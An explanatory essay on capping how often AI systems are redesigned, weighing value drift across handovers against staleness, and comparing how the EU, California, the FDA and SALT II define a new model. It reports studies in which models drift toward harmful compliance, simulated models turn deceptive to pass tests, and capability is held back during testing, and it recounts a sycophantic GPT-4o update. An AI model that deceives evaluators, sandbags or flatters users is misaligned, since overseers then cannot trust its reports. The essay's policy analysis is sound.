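# Voluntary limits on how often AI systems are redesigned: the pressures against them and who could enforce them

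## What a redesign cap is and why someone would want one

A redesign cap is a limit on how often the owners of an AI system may replace it with a newly designed one. Suppose a government relies on an AI system to run its power grid and advise its ministers. Years of testing have given officials good reason to trust the system, and the law lets them replace it at most once every ten years. Between replacements, they may repair it and update its information, but not commission a new design. Developers elsewhere have no such rule and release new systems every few months. The government accepts this disadvantage because each new system may have slightly different goals from the one it replaces, and people may notice too late.

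Ten years is a very long time in the AI industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released more than a dozen models in a single month, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*. All three released new flagships between 9 and 18 November 2026 (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index within days (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). An owner who installed one of those flagships under a ten-year cap would keep it until late 2036.

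### How developers train, update and replace a model

Developers make a large language model, the kind of system behind Claude or ChatGPT, in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts text well across a huge body of writing. The result is a base model, which *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) describes as a model of human language. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant and instil most of what people mean by a model's values: what it helps with, what it refuses and whose instructions it follows. The training data for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included web pages up to March 2025, work by paid contractors, data from users who had opted in and data that Anthropic generated, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

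After releasing a model, a developer may keep updating it for a time, for instance by training it a little further or adding a safety filter. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the later stages: a "legacy" model receives no more updates, a "deprecated" one is unavailable to new customers and has a retirement date, and requests to a "retired" one fail. Customers should have moved to a replacement before the model is retired.

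Developers often build a new model instead of improving the old one. They may pre-train a new base model from scratch and then repeat post-training, so the old model's values do not carry over automatically. People have to instill those values again and check that it worked. A redesign cap makes this handover rarer. A generation is one AI system between two redesigns, and value drift is gradual change in what a line of systems aims at as each is modified or builds the next.

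Developers now give much of this work to the current model. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Claude also runs experiments. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open AI safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored them on how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling they closed. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

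Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour, and the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. These figures should be treated with some caution because Anthropic was evaluating its own product and another Claude judged the main comparison.

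Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to "in the near future" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). This process, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems that then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Clark as saying that each version of Claude could then come from the previous one with no human involved.

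This gives errors a second way to spread, because a flaw in the old system can reach the new one through the code the old system writes or the test results it reports. Favaro and Clark think that today's rare cases of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developers intended) could compound in this way until people lose control. They also acknowledge that well-aligned models might find safety methods that humans have missed, or halt development if they can't find any.

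### The drift argument

Computers can store a system's parameters practically without loss. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) explain in *AGI and Lock-in* that when an institution keeps several copies, the chance of random damage corrupting a majority of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. A system that nobody changes could therefore keep identical parameters for centuries. Error correction doesn't protect against losses during a redesign, because it only preserves what already exists and the designers are building something new. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest that a group trying to preserve its values might prefer to hand over once to an AI system that mostly shared them, rather than pass them through many human generations with some loss at each, if the AI system never had to make another imperfect handover.

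The arithmetic behind this preference is short. Let p be the probability that one handover fails to preserve the intended values, and n the number of handovers. If each handover succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that the values survive all of them is

(1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and a redesign every year for a century, n is 100 and the chance is about 37%. With one redesign per decade, n is 10 and the chance is about 90%. The 1% is an illustration and not an estimate, so it is worth seeing how the chance of lasting a century moves with other values:

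| Chance of failure per handover | Redesign every three months | Redesign every year | Redesign every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 67% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 2% | 37% | 90% |
| 5% | almost nil | 0.6% | 60% |

As long as p is small, the answer depends on little more than p multiplied by n. Making handovers ten times rarer does about as much good as making each one ten times more reliable. A cap is attractive, then, to people who can control how often they redesign but don't know how to redesign more safely. (It also matters whether a ten-year jump is riskier than a one-year jump, which the section on the form and length of the limit takes up.)

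Researchers studied how to make a single handover reliable well before the current models existed. According to Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, a central aim of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the theory of AI safety, was to build an agent that is willing to modify itself and very probably still pursues the same goal afterwards. The main difficulty was logical, because an agent cannot formally trust that whatever it believes is true, which makes it hard for the agent to trust a successor that reasons the same way.

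### What the formula leaves out

The assumption that handovers fail independently is doubtful, because developers reuse methods and tests from one generation to the next, and whatever spoils one handover may well spoil others. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes one way this can happen: if developers revise an evaluator (the test or model that judges new versions) using outputs it approved earlier, they may reinforce its blind spots with each round. Suppose a developer's method has a 50% chance of never failing and a 50% chance of failing in 2% of handovers. The average failure rate is still 1%, but yearly redesign over a century now has about a 57% chance of preserving the values, rather than 37%, while one redesign per decade has about a 91% chance. The cap still helps, but by less than it would if failures were independent. A long run of good handovers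 would also be some evidence that the method is sound, provided that someone can tell a good handover from a bad one.

The value of p could also change over time. If research halved it at every handover, starting from 1%, the total risk would stay below 2% no matter how many handovers followed, and a cap would protect against very little. But p could rise if models took over more of the design while people understood less of it.

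Experiments have not settled which is more likely. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) report the most worrying result in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They trained models to imitate the answers those models gave when shown some harmless extra text, and used each round's model to teach the next. At first, the models refused or safely answered every training request. In the worst configurations, their compliance with harmful requests from a separate benchmark rose from roughly 30% to more than 90%. Scores on mathematics and instruction-following held up, so a developer who tracked only ability would not have noticed the problem. The effect was stronger in larger models.

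The experiment does not give a reliable estimate of p. It covered two model families, with no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and the explanation is still a hypothesis. Harmless training requests picked at random did not produce the effect. The rounds were also small training steps, which many people would call updates, so a cap that counted only new designs would not have prevented the effect.

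Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *SAHOO*, where they let an 8-billion-parameter model improve its answers over as many as 20 cycles. Their measure of drift rose early and levelled off by the third to fifth cycle. But the model was refining answers, not producing a successor, and the paper gives the share of tasks that settled down as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

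Actual releases are closer to the handovers at issue. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares eight releases from four families by how often hostile prompts drew harmful responses. That rate rose by 8% for the GPT models and 10% for the Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. The formula can't represent handovers that made models safer, because it treats values as either intact or permanently lost.

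Repair may be the most important omission. Finnveden and colleagues list several methods an institution could use. It could reset a system to a known safe state, have tested systems supervise untested ones, or put a decision to many systems with slightly different histories and take the majority vote, which removes random errors but not shared ones. If such checks caught and reversed nine failures in ten, they would cut an effective failure rate of 1% to 0.1%. The values would then have about a 90% chance of surviving a century of yearly redesigns, even without a cap.

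It is unclear whether checks can be that good. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) used a computer simulation to study populations of models under testing. In most cases, the population collapsed into deceptive models that scored highly but had little of the intended value. Only the combination of improving the evaluators and adapting the tests brought significant gains on every measure. This suggests a reason for a cap that doesn't depend on the formula, which is that longer gaps between handovers leave more time to find out whether the checks work.

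Drift can also happen without any failed handover. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population in which aligned AI systems grow slightly more slowly and, in one case, get nothing in return. With a 5% growth penalty per AI generation and 50 AI generations in one human generation, the aligned type's abundance relative to the self-directed type falls to about 8% of its starting level, since 0.95^50 is roughly 0.077. The expression resembles the survival formula, but here the decline comes from competition between types of system, not from any line losing its values by mistake. Ten AI generations in the same period would leave about 60%, but a single careful owner could not achieve this because the cap would have to cover the whole population.

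A cap also does nothing about change within a generation. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes agents whose behaviour shifts over long use without retraining, because earlier outputs and shared memory feed into later outputs. Finnveden and colleagues worry that the new facts a system must learn over years of service might change its values, if those values are not cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking. If this happened with a probability of 1% in each year of service and nobody repaired it, the probability that the ten-yearly schedule preserves the values for a century would fall from 90% to about 33%. Anyone who wants a cap to keep values stable therefore also needs some form of monitoring and reset.

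### Staleness and the pressures against a cap

The main drawback of a cap is staleness, the gap in ability, knowledge and defences between an unchanged system and what developers could now build. Even ordinary models become a little stale. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026 with knowledge that ends in June, and Anthropic will not retire it before November 2027, according to TecAdmin. By then its knowledge will be more than sixteen months old. A search tool can fill in missing facts, but it helps less when a system reasons worse than its competitors or has a weakness that nobody knew about when it was designed.

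An owner with no rivals or enemies could tolerate an outdated system. But rivals who keep redesigning will pull ahead, and customers, investors or generals will ask why their own side is standing still. Attackers will have years to study one fixed target with improving tools. The remaining pressure comes from unilateral restraint, which means holding back without any commitment from rivals to do the same. Anthropic doubts how much this achieves. In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark write that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who is in front. If the new leader is less careful, the owner will have accepted the cap's disadvantages and the world may be no safer.

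How much these pressures matter depends on whether the cap is voluntary or imposed. Owners adopt a voluntary cap by choice and can drop it when it becomes a burden. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model (one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached) to improve later ones is a much milder voluntary limit. An imposed cap comes from a legislature, a regulator or the parties to a treaty, and its force depends on whether they can detect and punish breaches. It can also bind an owner's rivals, which a voluntary cap cannot do. Some commitments fall in between. For example, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify.

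## Deciding what counts as a new generation

A cap of one redesign every ten years works only if people can tell a redesign from an update. The owner of a capped system will usually want to call a change an update, since only redesigns count toward the cap. If the definition of a redesign is too narrow, the owner can rebuild the whole system piece by piece without ever using one. But a definition broad enough to prevent this may also cover security fixes, and the owner may then have to leave a known security hole open for years.

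The way developers work makes it hard to decide when a model counts as a new generation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that developers don't always start from scratch. They also fine-tune existing models (train them further on a narrower set of examples), combine them, or scaffold them (surround them with software such as search tools and memory). Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that counting every small tweak as a new model would be unworkable, while a more general definition could easily miss important changes.

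### Six possible tests

The simplest rule would start a new generation whenever the owner pre-trains a new base model. This would count every system built from scratch but miss changes made in post-training, where most of a model's values come from. Post-training used to take about 1% of a model's training compute (the number of calculations that go into training it). Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 observers put the share at 10 to 20% and many expected it to rise. Under this rule, an owner could keep one base model for fifty years and build a new assistant on it every year. The owner could also keep training the old base model on new text, so that no run ever counted as new.

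A limit on added training compute would close part of this gap. If a new generation started with any change that used more than a third as much compute as the original training, heavy post-training would count as well as a full retrain. But someone would have to decide what to include in the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include compute used to generate artificial training data, work repeated after a run crashes, or an experiment that brought no improvement. The owner could shift work into any excluded category to keep it from counting, and more efficient training methods would let the owner do more under the same limit.

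Training compute is also a weak guide to how much a system has changed. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill. The o1 models did better when given more time to work on a question, without further training. And values can shift after very little training, as they did in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' small rounds of self-imitation.

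A capability test would compare the changed system's scores on agreed tasks with the original's, regardless of how the owner made the change. If the changed system did better by more than a set margin, it would count as a new generation. The test would cover improvements that come from new tools or more thinking time. But it would not cover a system that kept the same ability and acquired different values, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models did. An owner could also hold back some of the system's ability during testing, or release a large improvement in steps smaller than the margin. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties bring legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for them. An owner who stood to lose ten years' allowance because of a high score would likewise have a reason not to look for greater ability.

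Testers could instead put the old and new systems through the same situations and record how often the two differed in what they refused, whose instructions they followed and whether they reported their own mistakes. This comes closest to measuring the values themselves. Its main weakness is that testers can only compare behaviour in situations they thought of. The owner might also train the system on the test questions, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere.

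A limit could also treat a new architecture, meaning a different arrangement of the network's parts, as a new generation. This makes some sense because the methods people use to inspect the old system may not work on an unfamiliar design. But developers can discard every parameter and retrain from scratch on the same architecture, so an owner could redesign the system as often as it liked without reaching the limit. A modest architectural change that made the system cheaper to run, however, might count as one of the permitted redesigns.

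Product names are easy to check but almost useless for deciding what counts as a new generation. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it flatter people. When a user said they had stopped taking their medication, the model replied that it was "so proud" of them. OpenAI withdrew the update, and the model was called GPT-4o throughout. If a cap counted names, owners would avoid it by keeping the same name.

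### Counting risky changes, including those that seem to go well

The behaviour test fits badly with the reason for having a cap, even though the danger is a handover that alters values. People want a cap because they doubt that testers can reliably detect altered values. If testers could, the owner could reject every bad successor and redesign as often as it liked. A cap that counted only the changes testers noticed would leave out the undetected changes that worry people.

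It makes more sense to count every occasion when values could be lost, as the survival formula does, whether or not anyone finds a loss afterwards. A new pre-training run clearly counts, and so does a large amount of further training, but nobody has established how the chance of altered values grows with the amount. Setting the threshold at one third, one tenth or any other fraction is therefore a judgment about risk, and a cautious owner would set it low.

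Behaviour tests are still useful within a generation for detecting updates that change the system's values. If the tests detect such a change, the owner should restore the previous version. The owner should not be able to keep the altered system by declaring it a new generation, even if the limit allows another redesign, because counting a bad handover toward the limit does not make it acceptable.

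### How the EU, California and the FDA draw the line

No existing rule limits how often a developer may redesign a model. Lawmakers distinguish new models from old ones to decide who must produce documents or seek a fresh review, and that purpose affects where they draw the line.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a summary of the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and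 a third of 10^23 for others.

The Commission expects few current modifications to reach this threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the cases in which a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional. Even then, the modifier's duties generally cover only the modification, although someone who modifies a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

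The AI Act treats the original developer very differently. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything this developer builds on the same large pre-training run is part of the same model's life cycle and is "never a new model", even after release. An outside company that added 40% to the training compute would become the provider of a new model, while the original developer could add 200% and still have the old one. This is reasonable in the AI Act because the original developer already has duties throughout the life cycle. In a redesign cap it would be a serious loophole, because the original developer is usually the one the cap needs to restrain.

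California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, describes its threshold for a modified model in words, while the EU sets a fraction. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An earlier California law on training-data documentation also depends on "substantial modification", according to CalMatters' *SB 53*.

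A vague standard is harder to evade on a technicality. It works fairly well for transparency reports, because a developer who is unsure whether one is required can publish it at modest cost. Under a cap, a developer who admitted to a redesign would be unable to make another for years, so one who was unsure would probably argue that no modification was ever substantial. A regulator using California's wording would need to rule on doubtful cases before the developer made the change, while it was still easy to abandon.

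SB 53 also shows the problem with counting releases. Its transparency report is due when a developer makes a model available, but a company could train four models in a row, use each to help build the next, and release only the fourth. The values would have been handed over several times, while the public saw only one handover. Mayer Brown (2025) lists a separate duty in SB 53 to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of frontier models. A cap meant to limit value drift would likewise have to count training runs rather than releases, so that it covers models that are never released.

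The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a third approach for medical AI, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress added to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 2022 as section 515C. A manufacturer describes in advance the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what benefits and risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time, though a change outside the plan may need one. For instance, a plan might allow a company to retrain a stroke-detection program on images from a new brand of scanner, provided the program still finds at least as many strokes.

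The statute requires another manufacturer seeking to show that its device is equivalent to one already on the market to compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one altered under a plan. This is a useful protection against gradual change because it prevents a long series of permitted changes from becoming the starting point for the next device.

This idea could be applied to a cap by attaching a list of permitted updates to each generation. The owner and the enforcer would agree on the list before either knew which changes the owner would later want. But a stroke detector does one job, and doctors can check its answers. Nobody could list all the changes a general-purpose system might need over ten years, especially fixes for attacks that no one has invented yet.

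### SALT II and the missile that may or may not have been new

In SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons signed in June 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to define exactly what counted as a new design. The Carter administration had proposed a ban on all new types of land-based intercontinental missile. The Soviets refused, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), and the two sides settled on one new type each. The Americans could go ahead with their planned MX, and the Soviets could choose a missile with either one warhead or several. Ralph Earle, who led the American negotiators at the end of the talks, later called the rule only "a gesture" toward the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

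The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) defined new missiles by comparing them with those that the two countries had flight-tested by 1 May 1979. A missile was new if it had a different number of stages or a different type of fuel, liquid or solid, in any stage. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight is roughly the payload: the warheads, the equipment that releases and aims them, and the decoys.

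Because the comparison always went back to 1979, neither side could keep enlarging a missile by 5% and calling the result an existing type. Fifteen such steps would have doubled it. Designers would still be adjusting the one permitted new type during its early tests, so its baseline was fixed at the 25th launch or the last launch before deployment, whichever came first. Over the final twelve of those launches, no dimension could vary by more than 10% between launches. This left designers some freedom to experiment but made it harder to keep the baseline vague. The treaty also allowed larger reductions in weight if a side removed warheads or decoys.

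The Soviets first tested the SS-24, a missile with several warheads, in October 1982 and told Washington this was their new type. According to State Department records, they tested another missile, the SS-25, in February 1983. Moscow described it as a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s, and SALT II allowed modernisation within the 5% limits.

The main dispute was over throw-weight. The Washington Post reported that American officials put the SS-25's throw-weight 50% above the SS-13's. Another press account, *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, reported that the administration believed the SS-13 could carry only half as much as the SS-25, a difference of 100%. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. For him to be right about the 50% figure, the errors would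 have had to be large. If the American estimate was 16% too low for the SS-13 and 20% too high for the SS-25, the real difference would have been only 5%.

Neither side had evidence that the other would accept. The Soviets did not disclose their missiles' specifications, so American analysts watched test flights and intercepted telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground. The Soviets encrypted much of this telemetry, most heavily on the SS-25. SALT II prohibited encryption only where it impeded verification, and American negotiators conceded that deciding when it did so was a "judgment call". *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (Gertz, 1985) described a secret American report which found that the encryption had kept the United States from identifying the characteristics of new and modernised missiles.

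The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) found that the SS-25 was a prohibited second new type of missile. It also argued that the SS-25 violated SALT II even if it was an existing type. The treaty banned testing an existing type with a single warhead that weighed less than half the missile's throw-weight, because a missile with so much spare payload could later carry more warheads. SALT II restricted both new and existing types, so the Soviets could not avoid its limits by choosing how to classify the missile.

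The Soviet Union deployed the missile anyway. A Soviet spokesman denied any breach (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*), and by June 1986 the American defence secretary counted 72 SS-25s in the field. By then President Reagan, citing Soviet noncompliance, had announced that the United States would exceed the numerical limits of SALT II, which the Senate had never ratified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) had agreed that the Soviets were exploiting loopholes, but doubted that Washington could prove many of its charges and thought that the most Moscow could gain was a few years' head start on a second missile.

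The 5% tolerance was precise, but the two governments had no agreed SS-13 figure to apply it to. The designers of a redesign cap can avoid this mistake more easily than missile negotiators could. They can test the original system together on the day the cap begins, record the results and store an exact copy, so nobody has to estimate the baseline years later. They should also choose an event that outsiders can observe. SALT II counted flight tests and deployments, so American officials could say that Midgetman, a second new American missile then in early development, broke no rule because it was far from its first flight. A cap that counted only releases would similarly let developers work on a new system freely until its release.

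A precise list also leads to arguments over what belongs on it. Edward Rowny, an American negotiator, recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the definition of a new type caused trouble again in later talks, when the Soviets refused to count throw-weight, which he considered the best measure of what a weapon could do.

### Five changes under the six tests

Return to the government whose AI system runs the power grid. Suppose that its owner makes five kinds of change:

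- a safety patch, which trains the system to resist a newly discovered attack and uses 0.1% of the original training compute
- a fine-tune on the ministry's records, which uses 10%
- new tools, which let the same model run programs, keep a memory and operate switches on the grid, with no training
- continual learning, in which the system trains on each day's events and uses 0.02% a day
- a full retrain, in which the developer pre-trains from scratch with the same architecture and the same amount of compute

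The table shows which of these would start a new generation, using one third of the original compute as the threshold.

| Change | New pre-training run | Added compute above a third | Jump in ability | Changed behaviour | New architecture | New name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety patch | No | No | No | Possibly | No | Owner's choice |
| Fine-tune | No | No | Possibly | Possibly | No | Owner's choice |
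| New tools | No | No | Yes, if testers include the tools | Possibly, if testers include the tools | No | Owner's choice |
| Continual learning | No | Not on any one day | Possibly, over years | Possibly, over years | No | Owner's choice |
| Full retrain | Yes | Yes | Possibly not | Possibly not | No | Owner's choice |

The full retrain discards every parameter of a system that officials spent years learning to trust. Yet if the new system performs about as well as the old one and behaves normally in tests, it would count as a new generation only under the pre-training and compute rules. A cap therefore needs at least one of those rules.

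Giving a model new tools doesn't change its parameters, so no handover has taken place and there is little reason to count the change against the limit on redesigns. But the tools could let a model that previously only gave advice cut off a city's electricity, and a flaw in its values that used to be harmless may become dangerous. It seems better to require separate permission for new powers than to stretch the definition of a generation to cover them.

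Continual learning fits the tests worst, because there is no day on which a new system replaces the old one. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that if a deployed model learned all the time, a rule that counted its learning as training might have to include all the compute used to run it. In the grid example, the daily training adds up to 7.3% of the original compute each year. The total would pass one third in the fifth year, but someone would have to keep track of it to notice.

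### How small updates add up to a redesign

Updates already change models a good deal. The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, published by OECD.AI, examined 143 changelogs (developers' lists of changes) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. Updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate than their first releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning.

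The study also classified 61.1% of updates as potentially increasing systemic risk, and only 4.8% as focused on safety and security. The first figure includes updates that only made a model available in more places, and it reflects what updates could do, not observed harm or changes in a model's values. But the accuracy figures alone show that a cap that ignored updates would miss a lot of development.

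Suppose the grid's owner releases a safety patch every month and a fine-tune every year, and lets the system learn daily. No single change uses close to a third of the original training compute. Over ten years, however, the patches add 12% of that compute, the fine-tunes 100% and the daily learning 73%. Together they add almost twice the original training, but the system officially remains in the same generation.

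A cumulative limit would prevent this by adding up all training since the generation began, so splitting a large change into small ones would no longer help. With the limit at one third, the owner in this example would reach it in about 22 months. To make the allowance last ten years, the owner could keep the monthly patches and two of the fine-tunes, for a total of 32%, but would have to give up daily learning.

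The limit must be measured against the original system, not the latest version. If each change could add just under a third of all the training so far, five changes would bring the total to about 4.2 times the original. The same problem affects behaviour tests. Suppose each quarterly update may alter the system's answers to 1% of an agreed set of questions, and the changes fall at random. After ten years, about a third of the answers would differ from the originals, even though every update had passed. If testers compared each version with the stored original and allowed a 5% difference, the sixth update would probably fail.

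Total compute keeps rising even if one update reverses another, so it measures how many opportunities there have been for something to go wrong. Comparing the system with the original shows how far it has changed, a figure the owner can reduce by undoing an update. A system could also change a lot with little compute, so an owner worried about drift would want both limits. The permitted change in behaviour would have to be larger than the ordinary variation between two runs of the same system, much as SALT II allowed for variation between test launches.

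Some of the original answers in a fixed baseline will become wrong. A system that advises on tax must follow the new tax law, for example, and nobody should count that as drift. Testers could keep separate questions about values, such as whether the system obeys an order to shut down or admits a mistake, and leave those unchanged for the whole generation. Some cases would still be hard to classify, and the owner should not decide which differences are harmless.

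If a cap on redesigns exempted all safety patches, owners would have a reason to describe every change as safety work. A patch that teaches a system what to refuse is also a deliberate change to its values. The Future Society wants full risk assessments for updates that expand capabilities, light treatment for minor ones and encouragement for those that improve safety. That is sensible for risk assessments, but a cap might work better if it counted patches against the cumulative limit and reserved part of the allowance for them. An owner who had used the rest on improvements could then still repair the system.

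### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these disputes by directing regulation at companies. Their example law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The developer would report regularly on whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, including those still in training. It would also report any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it called this a new model, a change to an old one or a new way of training.

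Supporters of regulating companies rather than individual models argue that frontier companies change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would not have to rewrite the definition as often. Regulators could also deal with dangers that don't belong to any one model, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems. A company might split itself up to stay below the spending threshold, but courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that a split would be easy to spot.

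This works well for disclosure because a company can describe all its activities without saying where one model ends and another begins. A cap is harder to convert because it has to count something. Lawmakers could limit how many major decisions a developer makes in ten years, but lawyers would argue about what counts as "major" instead of what counts as "new". Lawmakers could also limit the developer's total training compute, but they would again have to decide what to include.

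The spending threshold would also miss some of the owners for whom a cap makes most sense. The government with the grid system, for example, may spend far less than $1 billion a year on AI research, and it may buy each redesign from an outside supplier. In that case, the cap should apply to whoever owns and operates the system and to any supplier working on it. Regular reporting would still help, because the owner would have to record every change when it happened, even those it considered too small to count, and an inspector could add them up.

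## Choosing the form and length of the limit

Anyone who sets up a cap also has to decide which step in development to limit. A rule could make the developer wait before training a model, using it internally or releasing it to the public. Alternatively, it could allow a fixed number of redesigns per decade and leave the timing open. This choice affects how much of the development process the rule slows and how easily outsiders would notice a breach.

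### Four forms of cap

A minimum interval between releases is the easiest rule to check, because anyone can look up release dates. It delays customers' and competitors' access to a new model. But like SB 53's transparency report, it doesn't cover models that the developer uses only internally.

Including unreleased models already makes a large difference to estimates of how fast AI is improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. The acceleration became clear only when internal models were included, and someone who looked only at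 public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one sudden step.

A minimum interval between training runs would cover those internal models, so it would limit the handovers themselves. Between runs, the developer could still test ideas on a small scale, collect data and design the next system, which may recover most of the lost time. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, but continued its smaller-scale research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that his group, the AI Futures Project, used a forecasting model to estimate that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei accepts that the research will offset some of the delay but "by no means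 all of it", in the words of UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

A forbidden training run would be hard to spot from outside, since a data centre can be just as busy serving customers. An enforcer would need the developer's computing records or its own inspectors in the building.

Under a waiting period, the developer may train a new model but may not use it to build a successor until a set time has passed. This slows the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. The developer can continue the same research with its previous model and, depending on the wording of the limit, can release the new one to customers immediately. A breach could be as small as an engineer asking the new model to fix some training code, and nobody outside the company would see it.

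annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to make breaches easier to prove. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact parameters, and could use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The hash fixes the date on which the clock started and the version it applies to. The auditor would still need usage logs to know whether anyone had used the model early.

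The remaining form is a budget, such as ten redesigns per century. If every handover carries the same risk, this preserves values as well as a rule of one redesign every ten years, and it lets the owner replace a system early if it turns out to have a serious flaw. But the owner could use all ten redesigns in the first decade, and would then have to run the last system for ninety years or, more likely, ask for a bigger budget. A rule of one redesign per calendar decade allows less bunching, but the owner could still install one system on 31 December 2039 and another the next day. Requiring at least three years between redesigns would prevent both kinds of bunching and still leave some freedom over timing.

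An enforcer could check a budget fairly easily for a system in public service, because there would be few replacements to record and a new system running a power grid is hard to hide. But the budget should also count training runs, since the owner could build successors in private.

### The staircase proposal

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes a minimum interval between releases that starts short and grows. Developers would first agree to delay their next frontier release by, for example, two weeks. After each release, the minimum wait before that developer's next one would grow by two weeks, up to a maximum of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Minor updates and patches would not count. Developers would spend the extra time on safety evaluations, including attacks by outside testers.

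The post puts the usual gap between frontier releases at four to six weeks. The table starts from a four-week gap and shows the week in which a developer could make each release.

| Release | No agreement | Ceiling of 12 weeks | Ceiling of 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 36 | 36 |
| 5 | 20 | 48 | 50 |
| 6 | 24 | 60 | 66 |
| 8 | 32 | 84 | 104 |
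| 10 | 40 | 108 | 150 |

In the first two years, a developer would make nine releases under a 12-week ceiling and eight under a 24-week ceiling, instead of 26. The choice of ceiling therefore matters little at first but much more later, when a 12-week gap allows about four releases a year and a 24-week gap about two.

The gradual start should make the agreement easier to join, because no developer gives up much of its relative position when everyone slows down by two weeks at a time. If one developer broke the agreement, the others could shorten their intervals again.

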